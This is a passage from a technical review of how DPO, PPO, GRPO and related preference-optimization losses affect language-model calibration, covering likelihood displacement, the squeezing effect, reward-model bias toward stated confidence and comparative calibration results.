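This score has the same form as the earlier expression in brackets, but with the sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

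They tested the prediction by running DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The results matched the predicted order exactly. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The researchers also grouped pairs by edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, and the chosen responses gained probability in almost all of those sets.

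Displacement is therefore common but not inevitable. Dataset size may explain why the chosen reward fell in the *Cal-DPO* run on UltraFeedback but rose in many of these small sets, since earlier work found that more training examples make displacement worse. Displacement can also occur without SFT, as Razin and colleagues saw in base models.

Displacement can also change a model's behavior. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. When they used clearer pairs, with responses from other models and human labels, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate didn't drop.

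Factual preference data could have the same problem, because a right and a wrong answer to the same question often differ only in a name or a number, which makes them similar by most measures. Razin and colleagues did not test this case or measure calibration.

### The squeezing effect

If DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, the model's confidence depends on which outputs gain that probability. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that much of it goes to the output that was already the most probable. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses the model didn't generate makes even the desired outputs less likely.

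The effect follows from how logits become probabilities. In a simple example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient of its log-probability is −0.60, −0.30 and −0.09 with respect to the other three logits and +0.99 with respect to its own. One unit step against this gradient therefore lowers its own logit by 0.99 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Each of the other logits rises by its token's probability, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. The table compares this step with two other single steps from the same starting point.

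| Token | Start | Push down token 4 | Push down token 1 | Raise token 2 and push down token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Pushing down token 4 frees less than 0.01 of probability, so nearly all of token 1's 0.08 gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which nobody labeled as bad. Four more steps of the same size would bring token 1 to about 0.97. If token 1 is wrong, the model has become far more confident in it without any new evidence. Its top answer hasn't changed, so accuracy stays the same and ECE rises.

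Pushing down token 1 instead flattens the distribution, so squeezing depends on rejected responses that the model would rarely produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, also finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", for which the loss is already small.

The last column shows a complete DPO step, with token 2 as the chosen response and token 4 as the rejected one. The boosts to other tokens cancel, the chosen token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and the leading token's probability falls. So for two single-token responses to the same prompt, DPO works as originally explained, provided that each logit can move independently. In longer responses, after the first token where the two differ, the rejected response continues from text that the chosen response doesn't contain, so nothing offsets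 the downward push.

Razin and colleagues' experiments show that real networks can't move each logit independently. The chosen token in their experiments usually started as the most likely token, with a probability of up to 0.99, and still lost most of that probability to other tokens. A simple squeezing account would predict that it gained probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but they need to be distinguished when studying calibration. Displacement means that the chosen response loses probability, which may leave the model more or less confident overall. Squeezing raises confidence directly because the most likely response gains probability.

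*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) provides some independent support for squeezing in full-length responses. It followed 500 training examples during DPO, each with several variants of its responses. Every variant lost probability, the rejected responses and variants similar to them lost the most, and the freed probability went to the model's most probable output. However, these were programming prompts from the training data, and calibration tests use prompts that the model hasn't trained on.

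For unfamiliar prompts, the evidence is less direct. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of the DPO gradient that raises chosen responses from the part that lowers rejected ones. On familiar prompts, the raising part did most to move the model toward its final behavior. On unfamiliar prompts, the lowering part began to affect behavior later in training. The paper offers this as a possible reason DPO generalizes better than SFT. The lowering part could also extend squeezing to exam questions, but the experiment doesn't measure confidence in right and wrong answers.

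### Pressure that never reaches zero

Huang and colleagues offer an account that doesn't require the chosen response to gain. Let $\Delta$ be the preference margin divided by beta. Their theorem starts from the derivative of the loss on one pair:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)<0\quad\text{for every finite }\Delta$$

A larger margin always lowers the loss. According to the theorem, DPO therefore drives the logit gap between the two most probable tokens toward infinity on facts the model hasn't learned, so the probability of the top token approaches 1 even though the model has no basis for that answer.

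The derivative is correct, and it is the gradient weight from above. It never reaches zero, which is why pairs with a single label have no finite best margin, but it can become negligible. If a margin could move freely, it would eventually grow with the logarithm of training time, so doubling the number of steps would add only about 0.7 to it.

Reward models share this property with DPO, as noted earlier, and SFT on a single answer per question also never stops pushing that answer toward certainty. Huang and colleagues reply that ordinary text has many valid wordings, which keeps token probabilities under SFT well below 1. That is a fair point about conversational data, but similar pairs with conflicting labels would limit DPO in much the same way.

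The step from response margins to the top two tokens is the weak part of the proof. In the four-token example, if token 3 is chosen and token 4 is rejected, the ratio of their probabilities starts at 9 to 1. It can grow to 9 million to 1 just by shrinking token 4's probability. Tokens 1 and 2 would then have probabilities of 0.606 and 0.303, so their ratio would still be 2 to 1.

The theorem also covers only the prompts in the preference data. Huang and colleagues checked their 22,267 factual test questions against the training pairs and found one overlap. Only an experiment can show whether training on chat responses widens logit gaps on those test questions.

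### Ten epochs on Mistral-7B

They ran that experiment as a deliberate stress test. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, they trained on the same 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs, once with standard DPO and once with a capped version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{capped}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\,M_{\max})\big)\big],\qquad M_{\max}=3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin passes the cap, the pair contributes no gradient. The cap is slightly lower where the reference model is uncertain. With Mistral's vocabulary, an entropy of 3 lowers it from 3.8 to about 2.8. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO gave 153 confident errors, a fixed cap gave 142, and the adjustable versions gave between 138 and 143, so adjusting the cap made no clear difference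 compared with fixing it.

In the table, confident errors are again those with a confidence of at least 0.95, and accuracy plus ECE is again a proxy for average confidence.

| Epoch | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped | Average confidence, DPO | Average confidence, capped | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 1,630 | 1,591 |
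| 3 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 | 0.792 | 0.766 | 1,890 | 1,612 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 0.354 | 0.298 | 0.812 | 0.773 | 2,045 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 2,137 | 1,480 |

Under standard DPO, ECE rose by 12.8 points between the first and tenth epochs. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points, which accounts for more than a third of the rise. The rest came from an increase of about 8 points in average confidence.

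The cap prevented any loss of accuracy. It also lowered average confidence by about 4 points at the fifth epoch, but by the tenth the capped and standard models were equally confident, so the difference in their final ECE comes entirely from accuracy. The cap looks better when we count confident errors, with 850 fewer (35%) at the eighth epoch. Even so, stopping standard DPO after one epoch gives the same accuracy as ten epochs with the cap and a much lower ECE (0.282 instead of 0.363).

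The table's starting point is also questionable. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues report an ECE of about 0.377 after one epoch of standard DPO on the same data, and 0.357 before any DPO. The two sets of results agree almost exactly at the tenth epoch, so the table above may combine two ways of testing. If 0.377 is the right comparison, ECE rose by only about 3 points over the next nine epochs while accuracy fell by about 4. Average confidence would then have fallen slightly, and the rise in ECE would be due entirely to lost knowledge.

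Another result is hard to attribute to the cap. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.612 before training, 0.564 after standard DPO and 0.714 after capped DPO. The cap only switches off part of DPO's training signal. That could prevent the drop seen after standard DPO, but it doesn't explain the large improvement over the starting model.

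### From response margins to factual questions

On Mistral-7B, wider response margins seem to widen logit gaps on unrelated questions. Over ten epochs of standard DPO, the average logit gap between the top two first tokens grew from 3.61 to 4.51. At the first gap the leading token is about 37 times as probable as the runner-up, and at the second about 91 times. With the cap, the gap ended at 3.77. Since the cap acts only on the preference pairs, this is good evidence that wider margins cause the wider gaps.

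Changing beta gives similar evidence. Beta sets how far the responses' probabilities must move to reach a given margin. Huang and colleagues trained the same model for one epoch at three values of beta and tested it on the factual questions, which the earlier Pythia experiment on beta did not include.

| Beta | Logit gap | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 47.8% | 0.357 | 0.835 |
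| 0.20 | 3.79 | 47.4% | 0.370 | 0.844 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 47.2% | 0.377 | 0.849 |
| 0.05 | 4.07 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 0.857 |

All the changes are in the direction the sharpening argument predicts, but the effect is small. At the lowest beta, average confidence is only about 2 points higher than before DPO.

Other runs fit the proposed mechanism less well. Qwen3-8B's logit gap didn't grow during DPO, and the cap made no useful difference. The mechanism should have been easy to see in this model, because the proof assumes a reference model that spreads its probability widely, and Huang and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as having high initial entropy. When they replaced UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses, the peak margin on the training pairs was much smaller (9.0 instead of 36.7) and so was the logit gap on factual questions. Yet the model made 1,718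 confident errors, compared with 1,630 when trained on UltraFeedback.

Logit gaps and calibration are even less closely related. In the capped run, the gap stayed at about 3.8 from the eighth to the tenth epoch and accuracy didn't change, but ECE rose from 0.332 to 0.363. If those figures are comparable, something other than the first token's gap was raising confidence. One possibility is the answer's later tokens, since Huang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

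### How much of the explanation survives

The original explanation is most plausible when the responses are short and clearly different, such as a right and a wrong label for the same question, because DPO can then raise the probability of the chosen answer directly. It does not hold in general, because confidence can also rise while the chosen responses lose probability. This seems to happen with the Zephyr recipe. In the *Cal-DPO* experiment, DPO on UltraFeedback pushed the chosen responses below their starting probability. Huang and colleagues tested the public Zephyr model, which comes from the same kind of SFT model and the same dataset, on their factual questions. The entropy of its first token fell from 1.98 before DPO to 0.70 after it, so the model had become much more certain about how to begin its answers.

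The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that DPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses mostly by lowering the probability of rejected ones, and that some of the freed probability moves to answers the model already preferred. Squeezing explains how this could happen without the chosen response becoming more likely. The evidence doesn't yet show that squeezing on chat data raises confidence in wrong answers to factual questions, rather than just in the wording of the answers.

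The method from *Cal-DPO* would make a good test because it raises the probability of the chosen response, which standard DPO often lets fall. Researchers could train the same SFT model with each method until the margins match, then measure answer-token confidence on multiple-choice questions. The *Cal-DPO* model should be more overconfident if pushing probability toward chosen responses causes overconfidence, whereas the standard DPO model should be more overconfident if squeezing is the main cause.

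## How does PPO make a model overconfident, and does sampling its own answers help?

PPO can make a model overconfident in two ways. Its updates keep adding probability to whichever answer earns more reward, even if the difference is small. The reward model may also give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. Training on the model's own samples should avoid one kind of sharpening that offline DPO can cause, but it doesn't correct a biased reward. A limited search found no study comparing calibration after offline and on-policy training with the same loss.

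### How a small advantage becomes near-certainty

A response's advantage is its reward minus the reward expected for that prompt, and responses with positive advantages gain probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which start at 50% each. The reward model scores A slightly higher, there is no KL penalty, and each training step adds 0.1 to A's log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A's log-odds rise from 0 to 4.6, a probability of 99%, in about 46 steps, whether or not A is correct and however small the reward gap is.

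The fixed gain of 0.1 is a simplification. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, the average change in A's log-odds at each step is

$$2\,\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is A's probability and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The updates shrink as A approaches certainty, and they are smaller when the gap is smaller. If the first step adds 0.1, A needs about 270 steps to pass 99%, and with half the reward gap it needs about 540. A small gap therefore delays near-certainty but doesn't prevent it.

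GRPO is closer to the fixed-gain case because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, this leaves only the sign of the reward difference. The size of the gap also cancels out in large groups, and A passes 99% after about 98 steps whatever the gap.

The KL penalty gives training a stopping point, the optimum derived earlier. At that optimum, with a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 raises A's probability from 50% to 73%, and raising it to 99% requires a gap of 0.46.

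The experiments described earlier used much weaker penalties. Leng and colleagues started PPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for Mistral-7B, so reward gaps of 0.046 and 0.23, respectively, would be enough to reach a probability of 99%. Xie and colleagues used 0.001 for GRPO, and their rewards for right and wrong answers differed by one point, so the penalty could hardly have limited the final probabilities.

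Clipping limits how fast the probabilities move, but it doesn't limit where they end up. In the fixed-gain example, the first step raises A's probability from 50% to 52.5%, and no step changes either answer's probability by more than 10% of its value, so a 20% clipping range has no effect.

Training length also matters. The PPO runs by Leng and colleagues went through 20,480 prompts once in batches of 512, or only 40 rounds of sampling. This may be one reason stated confidence usually rose by only one or two points.

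### Does maximizing reward rule out calibration?

Xie and colleagues make a general argument from this kind of sharpening. SFT maximizes the likelihood of the training answers, so the model's probabilities come to match how often each answer occurs. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward instead, so the model becomes nearly certain of an answer that has even a slight advantage.

The argument works when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model can't tell a set of questions apart, and the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The likelihood of the correct answers is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But a model that gives A probability $p$ gets an average reward of $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 1. The model would then be 100% confident in A but right only 70% of the time.

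The TriviaQA results fit this account. When a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the best policy is to always say "Yes" if more than half of similar answers are right, and always say "No" otherwise. This would explain why GRPO moved the jump in self-evaluation confidence to the point where about half of the answers are right. DPO moved the jump to the same point, as the sharpening formula also predicts for a beta of 0.05 and an undecided reference model.

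However, the problem lies in what the reward measures, and reinforcement learning can produce good calibration with a different reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. If the true chance is 0.7, the average reward for stating $q$ is $0.7\ln q+0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 0.7.

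Bereket and Leskovec tested PPO and GRPO on simulated data and on a real task in which Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. PPO gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 on the simulated data and 0.038 on the gene task. Narrowing the clipping band from 20% to 0.1% made no difference on the simulated data. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 on the simulated data and 0.292 on the gene task, but it fell to 0.002 and 0.036 when they stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

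That division causes overconfidence because it magnifies the bonus for a confident success far more than the penalty for a confident mistake. Suppose three samples in a group state probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7. Their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10 if the outcome is yes and 0.45 if it is no. For the sample that states 0.9, dividing by these numbers increases the bonus about tenfold and the penalty only about twofold.

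| Stated probability | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.44 |

Without the division, training favors the correct probability. With it, training favors the most overconfident one.

The direction of this error depends on the rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting models, shows that the division can also flatten the stated probabilities or shift them between outcomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that the division moved the final probabilities by up to 0.19 in an experiment with a bonus for diverse answers. That experiment measured how the model spread its probability over answers, not calibration.

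GRPO results are therefore an unreliable guide to PPO when the reward depends on a stated probability. The difference matters less for Qwen3-4B's yes/no questions. With rewards of 0 and 1 and two possible answers, the standard deviation is the same whichever answer is right, so dividing by it changes the speed of training but not which answer training favors.

Maximum likelihood training, as in SFT, matches the frequencies in the training data, and Xie and colleagues tested their SFT model on the same kinds of tasks it had trained on. SFT on general chat data doesn't guarantee calibration on such tasks. In the Tulu 3 results, it raised the error rate among high-confidence answers slightly more than DPO did.

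### Reward models favor high stated confidence

PPO-based RLHF usually rewards what people prefer rather than correctness, so the policy update can amplify a bias in the reward model. Leng and colleagues looked for such a bias with RewardBench, a public test set in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random low score (0 to 3) or high score (7 to 10) to each response.

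| Condition | Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | Chosen and rejected, no confidence scores | The chosen response usually won |
| Scores reversed | Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high | The rejected response won much more often than before |
| Same chosen response | High and low confidence | High confidence consistently won |
| Same rejected response | High and low confidence | High confidence consistently won |

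The last two conditions are the most informative, because their responses differ only in the score. The reward models favored high confidence in good responses, which is reasonable, but also in responses that people had rejected. All the reward models in the study showed this bias, though its strength varied. It was weaker without the instruction to rate confidence.

The experiment compares only very different confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would rate an answer higher for stating a confidence of 10 rather than 8. That smaller difference matters in practice because most models already state confidence near the top of the scale.

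Tulu-2-DPO-7B showed the same bias when Leng and colleagues used its implicit reward to rate the responses. The responses differed only in their confidence scores, so DPO had raised the probability of a high score relative to a low one, compared with the reference model. DPO can therefore learn this bias from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the bias probably comes from people's preference for assured wording.

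The same paper tests more directly whether the bias reaches the PPO-trained model. In the ordinary PPO runs, the prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had few chances to reward high ones. In a second set of runs, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but added the confidence instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table below covers direct answers only and, as before, uses accuracy plus ECE as a proxy for average stated confidence.

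| Average confidence (%) | Llama3-8B, SFT | Llama3-8B, PPO | Llama3-8B, PPO with confidence prompts | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, PPO | Mistral-7B, PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 92.6 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| SciQ | 96.6 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.8 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Professional Knowledge | 91.1 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
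| Object Counting | 98.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GSM8K | 98.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 |

With confidence prompts, Llama3-8B stated almost complete confidence on every dataset, although it answered only 10% of GSM8K problems correctly. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is strong evidence that a biased reward model can cause severe overconfidence when the language model writes confidence scores during training.

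Mistral-7B's confidence rose much less than Llama3-8B's. Its KL coefficient was five times as high and its learning rate a fifth as high, and both differences would slow the sharpening. But the two models were also trained with different reward models, so the training settings may not be the whole explanation.

The smaller rise after ordinary PPO needs another explanation, since those prompts didn't include a request for scores. It may come from a general preference for confident wording or from the policy updates themselves. The experiment also measured only verbalized confidence, which can rise without any change in answer-token confidence.

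### The same loss with different samples

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their training responses come from, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. On-policy DPO, an intermediate method, helps separate the two differences. It samples several responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to the resulting pairs.

| | Offline DPO | On-policy DPO | PPO |
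|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Fixed dataset | Current model | Current model |
| Source of judgements | Original preference labels | Learned reward model | Learned reward model |
| Loss | Compares two responses | Compares two responses | Compares a response's reward with the expected reward |

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest comparison of training on a fixed dataset with training on a model's own samples. All runs used the IPO loss and models of 770 million parameters, across four preference datasets. The offline runs trained on the dataset's pairs, while the online runs trained on pairs sampled from the current model and labeled by a preference model trained on that same dataset. A much larger preference model, standing in for human judges, then compared the results.

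Tang and colleagues found that online training produced better responses at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and that its best results were better on all four datasets. If calibration damage grows with divergence, online training could reach a given response quality with less damage. This is only an inference, because they measured win rates, not calibration.

To test whether the benefit comes from the responses themselves, they also saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. Results barely improved on three of the four datasets and came close to online training on the fourth, so the order seems to matter. In an online run, each pair comes from the current model, but in the shuffled run many come from a much earlier or later version.

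*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) compared on-policy DPO, offline DPO and PPO on artificial tasks in which the reward depended on response length. On-policy DPO learned faster and reached better results than the other two when the best responses were improbable under the reference model. All three performed about equally when the best responses were already probable.

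These experiments measured reward and response probabilities, not calibration, but they give a reason for caution. Tajwar and colleagues classify both PPO and DPO as "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses instead of spreading it over all the good ones. On-policy DPO both samples from the model and trains explicitly against rejected responses, so it may concentrate probability faster than either of the other methods.

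### Why penalizing rare responses can sharpen a model more

The argument for on-policy samples concerns which responses training penalizes. Offline DPO penalizes the rejected response in each pair, even if the model would almost never write it. On-policy methods can penalize only what the model samples, so the average penalty on a response is proportional to its probability.

The four-token example from the discussion of squeezing shows how offline and on-policy steps differ. The tokens start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. An offline step pushes down a given token at full strength. An on-policy step gives that token a reward of −1 and every other token a reward of 0. The result below is the average on-policy update over many samples.

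| Penalized token | Token 1 at the start | Token 1 after an offline step | Token 1 after an on-policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 4, rarely produced | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.601 |
| Token 1, usually produced | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Penalizing the rare token 4 offline makes the model noticeably more confident in token 1. The effect nearly disappears on-policy because the model samples token 4 only 1% of the time. The on-policy push weakens further as token 4 becomes rarer, whereas offline training penalizes the same rejected response every epoch. The offline column leaves out the push toward the chosen response, which can offset the squeezing when responses are short.

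On-policy training also mostly corrects the answers that the model gives most often. This should help with confident errors, provided that the reward identifies them as errors. If token 1 instead receives a reward of +1 and the rest receive 0, the same step raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.69. A reward model that scores a common error as a good answer would therefore make the model more confident in that error. The risk may grow during training, since Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online model moved away from the original data.

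The evidence from full language models is less direct. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the model's most probable outputs, which matches the squeezing effect. Their formal result shows only that lowering the probability of suitable rejected responses helps the chosen response gain probability faster.

The results for chosen responses also depend on the data. Tang and colleagues found that chosen responses from the original dataset lost probability under both kinds of training, most clearly offline. Tajwar and colleagues also saw this drop with Pythia-1.4B, but chosen responses gained probability when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. That gain contradicts the *Cal-DPO* result for what appears to be nearly the same recipe. Tajwar and colleagues attribute it to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often come from models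 of different ability and so differ clearly in meaning.

Both responses in an on-policy pair come from the same model, so they are likely to resemble each other more than responses from two different models do. Similar pairs made likelihood displacement worse in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so sampling from the current model may reduce squeezing but increase displacement.

Sampling responses from the starting SFT model once, before training, may partly reduce overconfidence. Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked better when the responses came from a model close to the starting one. If rare rejected responses are an important cause of overconfidence, DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model should leave it better calibrated than DPO on pairs written by other models.

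## Do IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO distort confidence less than DPO?

There is no good evidence that IPO, KTO, SimPO or ORPO distort confidence less than DPO. In the one comparison that covers all five methods, their calibration errors differ by at most 0.7 points, too little to rank them. In a larger test, SimPO had a higher calibration error than DPO because it gave more wrong answers, not because it was more confident. In theory, the four losses should affect confidence quite differently, but a brief search found no experiment designed to test this.

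### IPO sets a finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

$\Delta$ is the preference margin divided by beta. It equals the log of the factor by which training has increased the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Azar and colleagues designed IPO for pairs with a single label. For these pairs, the margin that minimizes the loss is infinite under DPO but 1/2 under IPO. With a beta of 0.1, IPO's margin corresponds to the ratio growing by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, whereas DPO needs a factor of 3.5 billion to bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9.

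The gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that IPO's gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance from the target margin and reverses beyond it. Repeated passes over the same pairs should therefore do less harm than with DPO. The capped version of DPO also stops increasing the margin, but only at a value of up to 3.8, and its gradient never reverses.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO has the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard on near ties and too little on clear choices. Conflicting labels reduce the excess push on near ties. If a share $q$ of people prefer response A, IPO's optimal $\Delta$ is $(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. For a 60% preference and a beta of 0.1, that is 1, so A gets 73% of the pair's total probability if the reference model gave both responses equal probability. DPO's optimum gives it 98%.

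### KTO scores one response at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single responses labeled good or bad. Its name refers to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. The loss on a response is

$$\lambda_w\big[1-\sigma(s_\theta(x,y)-\beta z)\big]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_l\big[1-\sigma(\beta z-s_\theta(x,y))\big]\ \text{if bad}$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $z$ is an estimate of the current model's KL divergence from the reference model. The product $\beta z$ marks the zero point between gains and losses. As *SimPER* (2025) notes, the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ let developers count good and bad responses differently.

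The logistic function in KTO's loss flattens at both ends, but this gives little extra protection against extreme confidence, because KTO's gradient shrinks about as fast as DPO's once an example is well fitted. When a good response's implicit reward is 5 above the zero point, KTO's weight on its gradient is 0.0066, compared with 0.0067 for DPO at a margin of 5.

The two methods differ more on badly fitted examples. When a good response is 5 below the zero point, KTO's weight is again 0.0066, while DPO's weight at a margin of −5 is 0.993. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, which should reduce the harm from mistaken labels.

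Genuine disagreement between people is a different matter. Suppose 60% of labels call answer A good and 40% call it bad, with equal weights. If $u$ is A's implicit reward minus the zero point, the average loss on A is

$$0.6\,[1-\sigma(u)]+0.4\,\sigma(u)=0.6-0.2\,\sigma(u)$$

This always falls as A becomes more probable, so for any majority and any beta, the best policy gives A as much probability as possible. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones has the same effect, as described earlier.

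KTO's use of unpaired data could also make squeezing worse. Raising the probability of a chosen response can offset the squeezing caused by lowering the probability of a rejected one, but with KTO a bad response may have no good response to the same prompt.

### SimPO and ORPO drop the reference model

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) compares the average log-probability per token in the two responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives its loss as

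$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length removes the advantage that shorter responses get from having fewer probabilities to multiply. Without a reference model, the loss has no term that holds the trained model near its starting point.

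The constant $\gamma$ is called a target margin, but it works differently from IPO's target. When the chosen response leads by exactly $\gamma$, SimPO still pushes the two responses apart at half its maximum strength, and the push never reaches zero. A larger $\gamma$ therefore encourages more separation.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. In the notation of *GPO* (2025), the loss on one pair is

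$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, so any fall in that response's probability is costly. The second term compares the odds of the two responses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For long responses, the usual implementation takes $p$ to be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of a whole response is close to zero.

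### Predicted confidence for short and long answers

To see how much the losses differ, suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, A and B, the reference model gives each 50%, and training reaches its optimum. The table shows the trained model's probability of A at different levels of agreement among people.

| Loss and settings | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A | All labels favor A |
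|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.98% | 100% |
| IPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 52.5% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| KTO, equal weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 50.9% | 59.1% | 67.2% | 100% |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 50.9% | 58.6% | 67.7% | 100% |

SimPO and ORPO keep confidence close to the share of people who prefer a response here, while KTO becomes certain even when only a bare majority prefers it. When all labels agree, only IPO keeps confidence below 100%, and with a beta of 0.1 its confidence is still close to 100%.

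SimPO should sharpen long responses more than DPO does, but single-letter answers less. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each and start out equally probable, and 60% of people prefer the first. At SimPO's optimum, a typical token in the preferred response is 44% more probable than a typical token in the other. At DPO's optimum, the difference is only 2%, because DPO counts the total change over the response rather than the average per token.

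Preference datasets consist mostly of long chat responses, while calibration tests usually use short answers, so the net effect on test confidence depends on how training generalizes. IPO and SimPO compare only the two responses with each other, which allows likelihood displacement. KTO and ORPO each have a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response.

### Calibration scores for all five methods

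The same brief search found calibration scores for IPO, KTO and ORPO only in the paper by Abas and colleagues. The last column below estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.3% | 0.112 | 63.5% |
| DPO | 58.7% | 0.101 | 68.8% |
| IPO | 58.9% | 0.102 | 69.1% |
| KTO | 58.7% | 0.104 | 69.1% |
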